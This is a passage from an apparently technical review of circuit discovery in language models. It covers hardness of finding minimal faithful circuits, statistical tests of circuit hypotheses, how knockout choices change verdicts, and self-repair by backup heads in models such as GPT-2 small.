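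| Find one that is also subset-minimal | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Find a subset-minimal circuit of any size | Open | Open |
| Find a quasi-minimal circuit of any size | Polynomial time | Open |
| Count the faithful circuits | #P-complete | #P-hard |
| Find at most u neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Find at most k neurons that hit every faithful circuit | NP-hard | NP-hard |

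An NP-complete problem is hard to solve, but a proposed solution is easy to check. For a single input, this means running the circuit and counting its neurons. When the circuit must be faithful on every input, checking is hard too, so the problem moves up to the harder class Σ₂ᵖ. The class #P covers counting problems, so the count that took a few lines for six XOR components is infeasible in general. Adolfi and colleagues use the term "necessary circuit" for a set that shares at least one component with every faithful circuit. This is the same as a blocking set, so finding the smallest one is also hard.

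Finding faithful circuits remains hard even when the network is simple. Adolfi and his co-authors show that there is almost certainly no algorithm whose running time explodes only with the network's depth, its weights, its numbers of inputs and outputs, and the size of the circuit. Such an algorithm could be practical when these quantities are all small.

Settling for a nearly smallest circuit doesn't help much either. They rule out fast algorithms that always come within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest size, and schemes that can get within any chosen percentage of it given enough computing time. They also rule out three kinds of probabilistic algorithm, including those that are right with high probability. These results don't by themselves exclude a guarantee such as "at most twice the smallest size", and they cover approximation in size only. Approximation in the output is left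 for future work, although real circuit studies accept an approximate match.

Adolfi and colleagues introduced quasi-minimality as a tractable relaxation of minimality. The binary search quickly finds a quasi-minimal circuit and identifies one neuron whose removal breaks it. The guarantee is modest because all the other neurons might be superfluous. They extend the idea to circuits tested by replacing activations with those from other inputs, and finding a quasi-minimal circuit is tractable there too.

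They also consider whether any knockout of up to k neurons from a given set H changes the model's output. This problem is hard in general, but it can be solved by an algorithm whose running time grows rapidly only with the size of H. The algorithm is useful when H has ten members, but much less so when H is as large as the IOI circuit.

If monotonicity holds, a greedy search can find a subset-minimal circuit in a single pass, checking each component once. Without monotonicity, nobody knows whether a fast method exists, even for a single input, which is the open problem in the third row.

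### Does this apply to trained networks?

These results are about the worst case. Hardness proofs typically turn any instance of a known hard problem into a network, so that a fast algorithm for finding small circuits would also solve that problem quickly. The networks in such proofs are artificial, and training may never produce similar ones. So the results rule out a fast method that works for every network, but not one that works for GPT-2 small.

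Other NP-complete problems are often manageable in practice. For example, Hadad et al. used standard software to find minimum hitting sets, which is an NP-complete problem. Adolfi et al. point out that researchers could translate the NP-complete versions of circuit discovery into SAT, the problem of satisfying a logical formula, for which good solvers exist. This approach isn't available when the circuit must be faithful on every input.

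They nevertheless doubt that trained networks are easy cases. They argue that ACDC and similar methods find quasi-minimal circuits, which would explain why these circuits often contain superfluous parts, aren't faithful on new inputs and vary so much between tasks. This is plausible, but poor results from a heuristic are weak evidence that the problem is hard. A badly chosen threshold or replacement value could cause the same failures in a network where a better method would succeed.

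They mention redundancy as one structure that might make circuits easier to find. If many circuits are faithful, a search is more likely to find one of them, but a researcher then has less reason to treat that one as the explanation.

The hardness results also don't automatically apply to every kind of circuit. They cover searches over the neurons in a transformer's MLPs, but a graph of 144 attention heads is a different and much smaller problem. That graph is still far too large for brute force, so calling a circuit of heads the smallest requires a lower bound or a proof that greedy removal can't get stuck. Failing to shrink the circuit further shows only that it is locally minimal.

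## How large must a score be to count?

A complete circuit has "small" incompleteness scores, and a minimal one has components with "high" minimality scores, but neither definition sets a threshold. For the IOI heads, Wang and colleagues accepted minimality scores of 1% of the model's performance. That figure is hard to justify without knowing what a useless component would score in the same circuit. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, a 2024 study by Claudia Shi and colleagues, measures what useless components score and replaces "small" and "high" with statistical tests.

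### Five tests and their null hypotheses

A hypothesis test starts from an assumption, called the null hypothesis. It gives a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the assumption is true. Researchers reject the assumption when the p-value is below a level they chose beforehand, in this case 0.05.

Shi and colleagues begin with three idealized criteria. The circuit should perform the task as well as the model does (mechanism preservation), the model should lose the ability to perform the task when the circuit is removed (mechanism localization), and the circuit should have no redundant edges (minimality). The equivalence, independence and minimality tests check these criteria strictly. The sufficiency and partial necessity tests check preservation and localization less strictly.

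| Test | Null hypothesis | Test statistic | Reference distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit outscores the model on about half of all prompts (within a tolerance ε) | How far the observed share is from one half | Binomial, with success probability ½ + ε |
| Independence | The score of the model without the circuit is unrelated to the intact model's score | HSIC, a measure of dependence that also picks up nonlinear relationships | HSIC after shuffling one set of scores among the prompts |
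| Minimality | Removing this edge changes the score more than removing an irrelevant edge does, in over 90% of comparisons | Share of comparisons in which it does | 1,000 or 10,000 irrelevant edges |
| Sufficiency | The circuit is more faithful than at most 90% of random circuits | Share of random circuits it beats | 100 random circuits of a chosen size |
| Partial necessity | Removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random one in at most 90% of cases | Share of cases in which it does | 100 random circuits, from the whole model or from outside the circuit |

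The equivalence and sufficiency tests keep the whole circuit, the independence and partial necessity tests remove all of it, and the minimality test removes one edge at a time. None of them requires a search over subsets K, so the number of runs grows with the number of edges and reference samples, not with the number of subsets.

This saving means the tests can accept an incomplete circuit and reject the complete one. In the larger toy model, the circuit {E, A, B1} passed the faithfulness and complement tests although it omits B2. Removing any component also makes it worse, so it passes all three strict tests. The complete circuit {E, A, B1, B2} fails the minimality test, which removes B1 and B2 only one at a time. So the tests supply thresholds for faithfulness, the complement test and single removals, but not for knockout completeness.

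### Comparing an edge with irrelevant edges

Ideally, a researcher would compare each edge of a circuit with edges in the same circuit that do nothing, but nobody knows which edges those are, since the test is meant to find them. Shi and colleagues instead add edges that are probably useless, then remove them.

1. Take an edge e of the circuit C. Run the circuit with and without it, and average the absolute change in the score s over the prompts: δ(e, C) = average of |s(C) − s(C without e)|.
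2. Draw a random path through the model from input to output, with at least one edge that isn't in C, and add it to the circuit. The result is an "inflated" circuit.
3. Pick one of the new edges at random, remove it from the inflated circuit, and measure the change in the same way.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with new random paths, 10,000 times for the circuits in GPT-2 small and 1,000 times for the others.
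5. Count how often e's change is larger than the irrelevant edge's. If the count is too low to be compatible with a true share above 90%, call e unnecessary.
6. Divide the significance level by the number of edges tested, so that testing many edges doesn't produce false alarms. The circuit fails if any edge turns out to be unnecessary.

Suppose a circuit has 50 edges and the researcher draws 1,000 irrelevant edges for comparison. The corrected significance level is 0.05/50 = 0.001, and an edge counts as unnecessary only if it wins fewer than about 870 comparisons. An edge that behaved like a randomly drawn one would win about 500, so the test would easily identify it as unnecessary.

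Step 1 takes the absolute value on each prompt before averaging, so an edge that raises the score on some prompts and lowers it on others gets a high δ. The minimality score of Wang and colleagues compares two averages, in which such changes can cancel.

The procedure assumes that a random path has no effect. Some random paths will run through a component that matters, but the 90% threshold allows for this, since an important edge can have a smaller effect than a few of them and still pass. A harder case is when the irrelevant edges have almost no effect. The test checks only whether an edge's effect is larger than the background, not whether it is large, so an edge with a tiny effect passes. The circuit then counts as minimal even though a researcher could remove that edge without noticing a difference.

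### Which circuits passed?

Shi and colleagues tested six circuits. Two are in models that the program Tracr compiled from code, so the true circuits are known. One model reverses a sequence and the other computes the proportion of x's in a sequence. The other four circuits are in trained models: the IOI, greater-than and docstring circuits, and a two-layer model's induction circuit, which responds to a repeated word by repeating what followed it earlier.

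| Circuit | Knockout value | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr, reversal | Zero | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Tracr, proportion | Zero | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Zero | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Twin prompt | Fail | Fail | Unclear |
| IOI | Twin prompt | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Twin prompt | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The paper contradicts itself on the docstring circuit. Its main table lists the circuit as minimal, but an appendix reports that fewer than half of the circuit's edges stand out from irrelevant ones and that only the induction and Tracr circuits pass the minimality test.

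No circuit from a trained model passed the equivalence test. The IOI circuit came closest, outscoring the model on 24% of prompts, compared with 10% for docstring, 7% for greater-than and 3% for induction. The test counts only how often a circuit outscores the model, so a circuit that is slightly worse on every prompt fails, while one with large errors in both directions can pass.

Consistent with the failures on minimality, the researchers could remove about half of the greater-than circuit's edges and about a fifth of the IOI circuit's with little loss of faithfulness, starting with the edges with the lowest δ. The IOI circuit's faithfulness rose and fell during the removal, which they attribute to components such as the negative heads.

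Passing one of the three strict tests doesn't show that a circuit is good. The null hypothesis in these tests is that the circuit is good, so a circuit passes when the data are too weak to show otherwise. With the study's tolerance of 0.1, a circuit that beat the model on 2 of 10 prompts would pass the equivalence test (p = 0.18), but one that beat it on 24 of 100 would fail (p below 0.001). The researchers acknowledge that they didn't measure how often bad circuits pass. They tested the reversal model on the six orderings of three symbols and the induction circuit on 40 text sequences.

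The p-value also doesn't measure the size of a leak. In the independence test, the measured dependence was 0.001 for the induction, IOI and docstring circuits, yet induction passed with p = 0.67 and the other two failed with p = 0.01. The greater-than circuit failed even though its measured dependence rounded to zero. A failure here shows that some information about the task remains outside the circuit, but the amount could be too small to be worth explaining.

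The trained circuits did better on the milder tests, which presume that a circuit fails unless the evidence shows otherwise. The IOI and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's edges. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because even a random circuit of that size can easily lack an edge the task needs. If a task needs 30 particular edges and each is kept with probability 0.9, a random circuit has all of them only 4% of the time.

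In the partial necessity test, removing each of the four trained circuits did more damage than removing random circuits of equal size from the rest of the model. The docstring circuit no longer passed when the random circuits were drawn from the whole model. For IOI and greater-than, removing the circuit did more damage than removing the entire model, but only when the replacement values came from twin prompts, not when they were zeros. Shi and colleagues conclude that knockout damage isn't enough to judge a circuit.

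### The knockout value changes the verdict

Miller and colleagues showed how much the verdict on a circuit can depend on how it is tested. They kept the IOI circuit fixed and varied three choices: whether to knock out nodes or edges, whether to replace activations with means or with values from another prompt, and whether to distinguish token positions. The score ranged from below 0% to above 100% of the model's logit difference, compared with the published 87%. Knocking out edges at specific positions, which they consider the best match to Wang and colleagues' claim, gave a median well above 100%.

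A circuit's faithfulness score depends on how it is calculated. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences first and then computed a percentage. Computing a percentage for each prompt and averaging those gives a substantially higher score. Using more prompts for the mean knockout also raises the score. The same circuit can therefore pass or fail an 85% faithfulness threshold, depending on details that a paper might mention only in a footnote.

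The Tracr model that computes proportions shows why no single knockout setting is correct. One of its edges carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. The edge counts as necessary if its value is set to zero, because the model then fails, but as superfluous if its value is replaced with one from another input, because nothing changes. Miller and colleagues argue that the knockout is part of the definition of the task. For IOI, a circuit tested with zeros must include everything the model needs to output the right name, including whatever makes it output a name at all, while a circuit tested with means over similar sentences can leave that last part out.

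This bears on the results of Shi and colleagues, who used zeros as the knockout values for the proportion circuit and found every edge significant. If they had used values from other inputs, the position edge would presumably have failed. In their table, the circuits that did well on independence and minimality are exactly those tested with zeros. These circuits are also in the smaller or artificial models, apart from docstring, so the pattern doesn't prove that the choice of knockout is responsible. But the table can't be used to rank circuits without controlling for that choice.

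*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) offers a principled way to choose the value. It distinguishes two ways a knockout can hurt performance, deletion and spoofing. Deletion removes information that later components need, and only this effect measures what the component contributed. Spoofing gives later components misleading information, for instance by making the prompt look like a different one or by producing a combination that never occurred in training.

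Their method replaces the output of a component A with the constant a that does the least harm, meaning the one that minimizes the average of

L(M with A set to a, M),

where L measures how far the altered model's output is from the intact model's. They find this constant by gradient descent, starting from the mean. No other replacement that ignores the prompt can do better on average. Such a replacement is either a constant or a random choice among constants, and a random choice can't beat the best constant. Any additional damage from zeros, means or randomly drawn values must therefore come from spoofing.

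On IOI, the additional damage makes up most of the loss that researchers usually measure. Li and Janson found that, for the median component, the loss under the optimal constant was 11.1% of the loss under a zero knockout, 33.0% of that under a mean knockout and 17.7% of that under random resampling. That component looks nine times as important with zeros as with the optimal constant, so a fixed threshold for minimality would admit very different sets of heads under the two methods.

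The optimal constant suits a test of faithfulness because it lets the circuit perform as well as it can without information about the particular prompt from the ablated components. It suits knockout completeness less well because the best constant for a component depends on what else is missing, so the values for K would differ between C∖K and M∖K. The gap between the two would then no longer come only from the components outside the circuit. Every candidate K would also need its own optimization, and Li and Janson already ruled out combining their method with ACDC because of the computation this requires.

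### When the wrong average hides the circuit

Gao and Gao ran into the problem at a larger scale. To test their in-context learning circuit in Qwen3-4B, which has 1,152 heads, they replaced the output of every head except the named ones at the last token of the prompt. They measured the margin in nats (natural-logarithm units). A margin of 1.3 nats means the right label is about 3.7 times as probable as the wrong one. Some prompts used rare words such as "zorp" as labels, and others used symbols such as "foo".

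The replacement values first came from averages over natural text, and later from a matched prompt with the same format and the same pair of labels.

| Heads kept | Natural text: rare / symbol | Matched prompt: rare / symbol |
|---|---|---|
| All (intact model) | 1.13 / 0.55 | 1.14 / 0.55 |
| Named heads | −0.79 / −0.88 | 0.67 / 0.27 |
| As many random heads | −0.83 / −0.79 | 0.16 / −0.10 |
| None | −0.82 / −0.81 | 0.19 / −0.14 |

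With natural-text averages, the named heads do no better than random heads or none at all. A researcher who stopped there would have rejected the circuit. Gao and Gao explain that replacing a thousand heads with such distant values pushes the last token's vector away from anything the late layers have encountered, which is spoofing on a large scale. With matched values, the named heads keep about half or more of the margin while random heads keep almost nothing. (The named set had grown from 67 heads to 79 by then, but the rows for random heads and no heads show that the reference itself makes a large difference.)

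Comparison with the random set showed that the test can't distinguish between sets. The named heads' score of −0.79 would look like evidence against the circuit on its own, but every other set scores about the same.

Matching the format was not enough. The researchers' first resampling control took its values from the next prompt in the file, which often contained the same sentences with a different pair of labels. For the invented labels, the next prompt had the same mapping from sentences to labels, so it helped the circuit. The 79 heads appeared to beat the intact model by 0.49 nats on symbol labels, but fell 0.28 nats short once they fixed the error. For labels with a meaning, such as "animal" and "food", the next prompt had the labels swapped, so it gave the circuit the opposite answer.

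It also matters whether a score can be too high. Gao and Gao later enlarged the set to 189 heads. When run alone, this circuit exceeded the intact model's margin by 0.89 nats on symbol labels and 1.26 on rare ones. They treat this as success because the heads they left out mostly work against the answer. But although the enlarged circuit does the task, it doesn't reproduce the model's confidence. Measured as |F(C) − F(M)|, it is further from the model than a random set of heads, which fell short of the intact margin by 0.64 nats on symbol labels and 0.98 on rare ones.

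### An answer made of small contributions

The same circuit raises a harder problem for any threshold. Gao and Gao measured how much each head writes directly towards the answer and found none above 0.2 nats. They also measured a swing of 1.33 nats when they replaced the final sentence with one of the other class. A head can contribute at most 0.4 nats to that swing, by going from −0.2 to +0.2, so at least four heads are needed. In practice, 14 heads account for half of the swing and 46 account for 80%.

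In an idealized case, n heads each add M/n to a total of M. A threshold above M/n excludes every head, and one below it includes them all. Testing each head after removing a set K of the others doesn't change this, because each head still contributes M/n. Removing K is useful when two components are interchangeable, like B1 and B2, because removing one reveals the effect of the other.

The real heads have effects of different sizes, so a threshold separates them, but it doesn't separate the heads that matter from those that don't. Gao and Gao used a threshold of 0.03 nats to look for heads they had missed. In the first twenty layers, only one of 640 heads crossed it when removed alone, and 636 were within 0.02 of zero. Yet removing all the unnamed heads in those layers together reduced the margin by 0.29 nats on rare labels and 0.16 on symbols, a quarter or more of its value. Gao and Gao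 describe this as the sum of some six hundred effects of a few thousandths of a nat each.

A reference distribution like the one Shi and colleagues use would improve on a fixed threshold, because a small effect could count if it exceeded the background. But building one requires irrelevant components, and here the background components contribute to the task. Small effects are also harder to measure. Gao and Gao tested each head on 144 prompts, and detecting effects a tenth as large with the same reliability would take about 14,400.

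So no threshold on single-head scores can determine which heads belong to this mechanism. A threshold can still pick out heads worth studying, but a claim about necessity has to be about sets of heads. Removing twenty of the heads that read the labels reduced the margin by 0.74 nats, though no single one of them had an effect larger than 0.09. Removing twenty random heads from the same layers changed the margin by 0.02.

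Adding up the heads' individual effects only approximates their joint effect. In layers 22 and 23, removing the unnamed heads together reduced performance on rare labels by 0.36 nats, while their individual effects, positive and negative, summed to a reduction of just 0.01. Gao and Gao also removed seventeen readers and multiplied the output of the remaining three by four. This should have restored the answer if there were many readers only because each is weak, but it recovered only part of the lost performance. The readers apparently also carry different information, which scores for single heads can't show.

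### The highest score in a search is too high

The highest of many minimality scores and the largest completeness gap found in a search both tend to be inflated by measurement error.

The greedy search on the IOI circuit could have scored up to 2,150 candidate sets. If all the true gaps were zero and the measurement errors were independent, with a standard error of 0.1, the bias alone would make the largest measured gap average about 0.36. The real bias would be smaller because candidate sets overlap. It can't account for the reported gap of 3.09, but it could easily produce a gap of 0.2 or 0.3, the range where a researcher has to decide whether a circuit is nearly complete.

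One remedy is to require a higher score, as Shi and colleagues do when they divide the significance level by the number of edges. A single IOI head has 34 million possible sets K, so the same correction would raise the required score from two standard errors to about six, and the test would miss real but modest effects.

Testing on fresh prompts takes less compute. The researcher searches for K on one set of prompts, then measures the winning K's score again on prompts not used in the search. This second score has no upward bias, because those prompts did not influence the choice of K. For completeness, it gives a fair estimate of the gap for that K, and the worst gap over all K is at least as large. Optimal constants also need testing on fresh prompts, since gradient descent fits them to particular prompts.

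Gao and Gao followed this rule for their sets of heads. They ranked the heads on one draw of prompts and measured the joint effects on another, including the 0.74 nats for the twenty readers. The second draw guards against chance in which prompts were sampled, but because both draws used the same pools of sentences, it would not reveal whether an effect depends on those particular sentences.

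## What do backup components do to the tests?

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads in the IOI circuit while checking that they hadn't missed a name mover. They knocked out all three name movers at once, and to their surprise the model's logit difference fell by only 5%, from 3.56 to about 3.38. They then remeasured how much each head wrote directly towards the answer. Several heads that had helped slightly before the knockout were now the main contributors. The two negative heads also did less harm, and one of them, head 10.7, now wrote towards the right name.

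The researchers chose the eight backups from this second measurement, keeping every head that had an effect above 2% and didn't already belong to another class. They call this choice arbitrary. Some S-inhibition heads also raised the logit difference directly after the knockout, but they stayed in their old class.

The eight have little in common. Four of them (9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10) closely resemble name movers. Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to both names and copy both, which does little to separate the right one from the wrong one. Head 11.2 attends more to the subject, so it mostly copies the wrong name. Head 9.7 attends to the second mention of the subject. The paper's main text describes it as copying that name, while the appendix says only that it "writes negatively". These descriptions cover the heads before the knockout, so they don't show how each head acts after taking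 over.

The 5% figure is hard to reconcile with the paper's completeness results. In its minimality table, knocking out the three name movers lowers the circuit's score from 2.62 to 2.11, a loss of about 20%, while the full model loses 5%. If these figures are comparable, the incompleteness score for this class is about 1.3. It would still be about 0.8 if every score in the table were too low by 0.48, the difference between 2.62 and the published 3.10. Yet Wang and colleagues report small incompleteness scores for whole classes. The figures may come from different runs, but they suggest that some of the compensation comes from components that fell below the 2% threshold.

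### When one layer makes up for another

GPT-2 was trained with dropout, which switches off random parts of a network at each training step, and Wang and colleagues guessed that this had made the model robust to missing parts. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) looked for the same behaviour in a model trained without dropout, a 32-layer model with 7 billion parameters from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They tested it on 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of".

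Researchers measured the importance of each attention layer in two ways. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output raises the logit of the model's top answer, with everything else held fixed. The total effect is how much that logit changes when they replace the layer's output with its output on other prompts and let the later layers respond. In most layers the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large, since replacing the output also deprives later layers of information.

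The later layers compensated in two ways. When the researchers knocked out attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect. The late MLPs, which normally lower the top answer's logit, also lowered it less after the knockout. When middle layers were knocked out, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. When layer 23 was knocked out, its direct effect explained 92% of the variance in the later layers' compensation, and nearly all of that compensation came from the MLPs.

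McGrath and colleagues show that a model can repair itself without dropout. They conclude that this disproves the dropout explanation, but dropout could still have strengthened the effect in GPT-2.

They also give a small model of why an ineffective knockout is ambiguous. Let x be a component that normally outputs the value u, and let the model's output be

y = x + f(x, u),

where f is the response of later components. Suppose a knockout sets x to 0 and y doesn't change. One possibility is erasure, with f = −x. Then y is always 0, and x never had any influence on the output. The other is repair, where f is 0 if x = u and u otherwise. Then y is always u, and x was producing it until something else took over.

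The completeness test distinguishes the erasure model from the repair model. A circuit that contains only x outputs u in both. In the erasure model the whole network outputs 0, so the circuit is unfaithful and the test detects the omission with nothing knocked out (K empty). In the repair model the circuit is perfectly faithful, and the test detects the omission only when a researcher knocks out x.

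### Repair of single heads

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, moved from whole layers and narrow tasks to single heads and ordinary text. They replaced a head's output with its output on unrelated text and defined

self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect.

If a head contributes 0.5 to the correct logit and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. The experiments measured this over a million tokens for Pythia-1B, and also in other models, including GPT-2 and Llama-7B. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but it was rarely complete and varied widely from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's contribution, so removing the head raised the correct logit.

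Some of this repair doesn't come from any head or MLP. Before a model computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a scaling factor S, which is proportional to the vector's length. Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the stream shortens the vector, so the new factor S′ is smaller and everything that remains gets amplified. For a head in the last layer with no components after it, the change in the correct logit is

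(S/S′ − 1) · (original logit) + (S/S′) · (change in the head's direct effect).

Suppose the original logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. Ablating the head then changes the logit by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, so a 2% change in scale makes up for more than half of the head's contribution. In one head of Pythia-160M, the ratio was above 1 on 91% of the tokens where the head mattered most, and on all of them when the replacement value was zero.

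Rushing and Nanda put the share due to this normalization at around 30%, but warn that the number shows only that the effect exists and is sizeable. They describe it sometimes as a share of the self-repair and sometimes as a share of the head's direct effect. It isn't a share of the self-repair, because the calculation divides by the direct effect and limits each token's value to between 0 and 100%.

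I suspect normalization matters less on IOI. Rescaling multiplies the measured quantity, and the logit difference is just 3.56, so the same ratio of 1.02 would add only 0.07, far too little to replace three name movers.

Another part of the repair comes from neurons that normally cancel some of the head's output. Suppose a head adds x to a logit, and a later neuron reads that output and subtracts 0.7x. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by 0.3x instead of x. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure, and found that a few neurons often account for much of it. For one head in Llama-7B, the neuron that repaired the most, out of 11,008 in the last MLP, restored at least 10% of the head's effect in over 40% of cases. But different neurons do the repair on different prompts. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten repairers on more than 16% of the tokens.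 A complete circuit made of neurons might therefore need to include many that each matter on only a few prompts.

### The negative heads repair too

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains what the negative heads in GPT-2 small do. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict that "love" will repeat. Head 10.7 detects that the model is about to repeat a word from the text, attends back to that word, and lowers its logit. This usually improves the prediction, as it does here, where the right continuation is "war". It hurts performance on IOI because the correct answer is a name from earlier in the sentence.

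The negative heads do less harm after the knockout because the model predicts the name less strongly without the name movers, leaving less to suppress. To find out how much of the repair this accounts for, McDougall and colleagues measured how much each later head's contribution to the logit difference changed after the knockout, then divided that change by the sum of the changes over all later heads. The two negative heads accounted for 39% of the total.

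The backup heads respond differently to the same knockout. When the name movers copy a name, the backups attend to that name less, and when the name movers are knocked out, the backups attend to it more and copy it themselves. McDougall and colleagues tried to find the signal that controls this. Removing only the part of the name movers' output that raises the right name's logit hardly affected most of the backups, so those backups must be responding to something else in the output, which nobody has identified.

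What looks like a backup after a knockout can therefore be one of three things.

| | In the intact model | After the knockout | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel component | Already does the job alongside the other | Carries on as before | Wang and colleagues' two identical circuits |
| Dormant component | Does little or nothing for this task | Takes over the job | The backup name movers |
| Side effect | Reacts to the other component's output | Reacts in the same way to a weaker signal | The negative heads, normalization |

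The tests handle side effects fairly well. The negative heads are active on every prompt, so researchers can find them without a knockout. A circuit can't leave out normalization, which runs in both C∖K and M∖K. Normalization can still make a minimality score too small, and Rushing and Nanda suggest holding the scaling factor fixed during a knockout, or at least not setting activations to zero. Parallel and dormant components cause the tests more trouble.

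### One table of scores, two different models

The toy model with A, B1 and B2 has two versions. B1 inhibits B2 in the version by uit de Bos and Arcuschin, whereas B2 is always active in the version with an OR gate. F is the same in both versions for every set of components, so they get the same results on every test that uses only F.

| Circuit | F | Largest incompleteness score |
|---|---|---|
| {A} | 0.5 | 0.5 |
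| {A, B1} | 1 | 0.5 |
| {A, B2} | 1 | 0.5 |
| {A, B1, B2} | 1 | 0 |

The two smallest faithful circuits share only A, which can't do the task alone. Only their union is complete, and it is larger than either. This model therefore has no unique "smallest sufficient circuit". A search that returns {A, B1} has picked one of the two arbitrarily, and its score wouldn't show that the other exists.

In the version with an inhibited B2, {A, B1} is preferable because the model uses B1 on ordinary prompts. But the faithfulness test can't detect this. To test {A, B2}, a researcher knocks out B1, which switches B2 on, and the circuit gets a perfect score. So a faithful circuit may describe a computation that the model can perform but never does when intact.

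Measuring direct effects in the intact model would settle the question, because B2 writes nothing there. Wang and colleagues found the name movers this way. If they had ranked heads by how much knocking each one out reduced the logit difference, they might have concluded that the name movers hardly matter.

### Overdetermination and preemption

Philosophers have long discussed the same problem. On the counterfactual theory of causation, an event depends on a cause if it wouldn't have happened without it, and a knockout tests for this dependence. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) applies two standard counterexamples to neural networks. The first is overdetermination. Suppose Suzy and Billy throw rocks that hit a bottle at the same moment, and either rock would have broken it. Removing just one of the rocks wouldn't have saved the bottle, so its breaking depends on neither.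 The second is preemption, in which Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle was. The bottle would still have broken without Suzy's rock, though most people would say that hers broke it.

Mueller classes backup heads and the Hydra effect as preemption. He argues that preemption is the easier of the two to discover, because a researcher can knock out the active component and see what replaces it. He also writes that a simple knockout would find the active component, but that is true only if the repair is incomplete. With a perfect backup, removing the active component changes nothing, so that component looks as idle as the dormant one. Real repair seldom seems to be perfect. Rushing and Nanda note that a few heads matter far more than the rest, so even a large reduction in their measured effect shouldn't hide them. The heads near the threshold are the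 ones likely to be misclassified because of repair.

Overdetermined components are hard to find because removing either one alone has little effect. In Mueller's example, two neurons feed a third, whose activation levels off as its input grows. Suppose each adds 5 to the input of a logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). With both present, the activation is almost exactly 1. Removing both lowers it by 0.5, but removing only one lowers it by 0.007, so a search that tests one neuron at a time would discard both.

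It is less clear whether this happens in practice. Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. He thought that when two components have the same effect, their effects usually add up, so removing either one makes a visible difference. The best candidates since then are circuits that overlap little and are active at the same time.

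He recommends switching components on as well as off. A component would count as a cause if knocking it out weakens the behaviour, or if forcing it to be active produces the behaviour on a prompt that didn't already elicit it. This could reveal B2 without anyone first guessing that B1 hides it. But it would also count components that could produce the answer but never do, which makes it more important to decide what belongs in a circuit.

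### Does a dormant backup belong in the explanation?

The case for leaving a backup component out of the circuit is that it does nothing on the prompts the circuit is meant to explain. McGrath and colleagues note that self-repair protects the model from a kind of damage it never suffers in use. Rushing and Nanda first assumed that models were deliberately repairing themselves, but grew more cautious when part of the repair turned out to be a by-product of normalization. They think further cases may be equally uninteresting. If so, the completeness test would require researchers to add components that explain only how the network reacts to being tested.

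The argument for including the backups is that a head that is dormant on one task may be active on another. Rushing and Nanda observed the IOI backups moving names on more general text, without any knockout. When they gave the backups in later layers the residual stream that the name movers read, the backups began to move names. This skips the layers in between, so it is still a drastic intervention, but it suggests that the backups can do the name movers' job and are normally inactive because an earlier head has already done it. An explanation that omits them may fail on a sentence only slightly different from the IOI templates.

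This fits what Rushing and Nanda call the iterative inference hypothesis, which says that many heads can do the same task and the first to do it leaves a signal that the task is finished. As evidence, they multiplied one head's output by three and added it to the head's own input. The head then contributed less, as if the task had already been done. They present the hypothesis as speculative and list evidence against it, including that induction heads and previous token heads don't appear to be repaired. This is also weak evidence against the idea that GPT-2 small has substitutes for the induction route in the IOI circuit. However, they measure self-repair only for what a head writes directly to the output, and in IOI these heads work through other heads.

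McGrath and colleagues ask whether responsibility for an output lies with the layer that produces it in the intact network or with the layers that would compensate if that layer were removed. They suggest that theories of actual causation, which deal with cases like Suzy and Billy, might help. Those theories would probably credit the active component, which is a reasonable answer to "what produced this output?" but doesn't predict what will happen when someone edits the model.

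I don't think researchers need to choose. They can list the backups, label them as such, and name the knockout that activates each one, as Wang and colleagues did for a whole class. But a completeness score doesn't account for these labels, so it penalizes a circuit for leaving out a dormant backup exactly as it does for leaving out half of an active mechanism.

### Removing the circuit and searching again

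If a network has a second way of doing a task, a search should find it after the first circuit is removed. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, the 2026 study of how models tell living things from objects, tested this in four models. For each model, the study took the smallest circuit that reached 85% faithfulness, deleted its edges from the graph, and ran the same search on what was left. It then repeated the experiment, deleting only the 20 highest-ranked edges. The table shows the most faithful circuit that each search found and, for comparison, the performance of the whole model without those 20 edges.

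| Model | Best circuit after deleting the first circuit | Best circuit after deleting 20 edges | Whole model without the 20 edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.00043 | 0.024 | 0.014 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.00018 | 0.033 | 0.031 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.00007 | 0.056 | 0.056 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.00003 | 0.016 | 0.015 |

The searches found nothing that scored much above 0, on a scale where the intact model scores 1. The researchers take this as evidence that their circuit isn't one of many equivalent sets of edges. They add that the searches could have missed a backup that appears only with a different objective or different data, or one spread over a much larger set of edges.

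A more basic reason for caution is that searching again comes close to repeating the complement test. The last two columns are nearly the same because a search is unlikely to find a circuit that scores much higher than the whole remaining model. It can gain a little by leaving out components that work against the answer, but if the whole remaining model scores 0.03, no circuit inside it is likely to score 0.85. Both tests have the same weakness, since deleting a circuit also deletes any early steps it shares with a backup, such as E in the larger toy model.

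The connection from the input to the first MLP is among the most important in these circuits. The first MLP seems to prepare information about the verb for later layers instead of writing the answer itself, so without that connection, a backup in the later layers might have no verb information to use.

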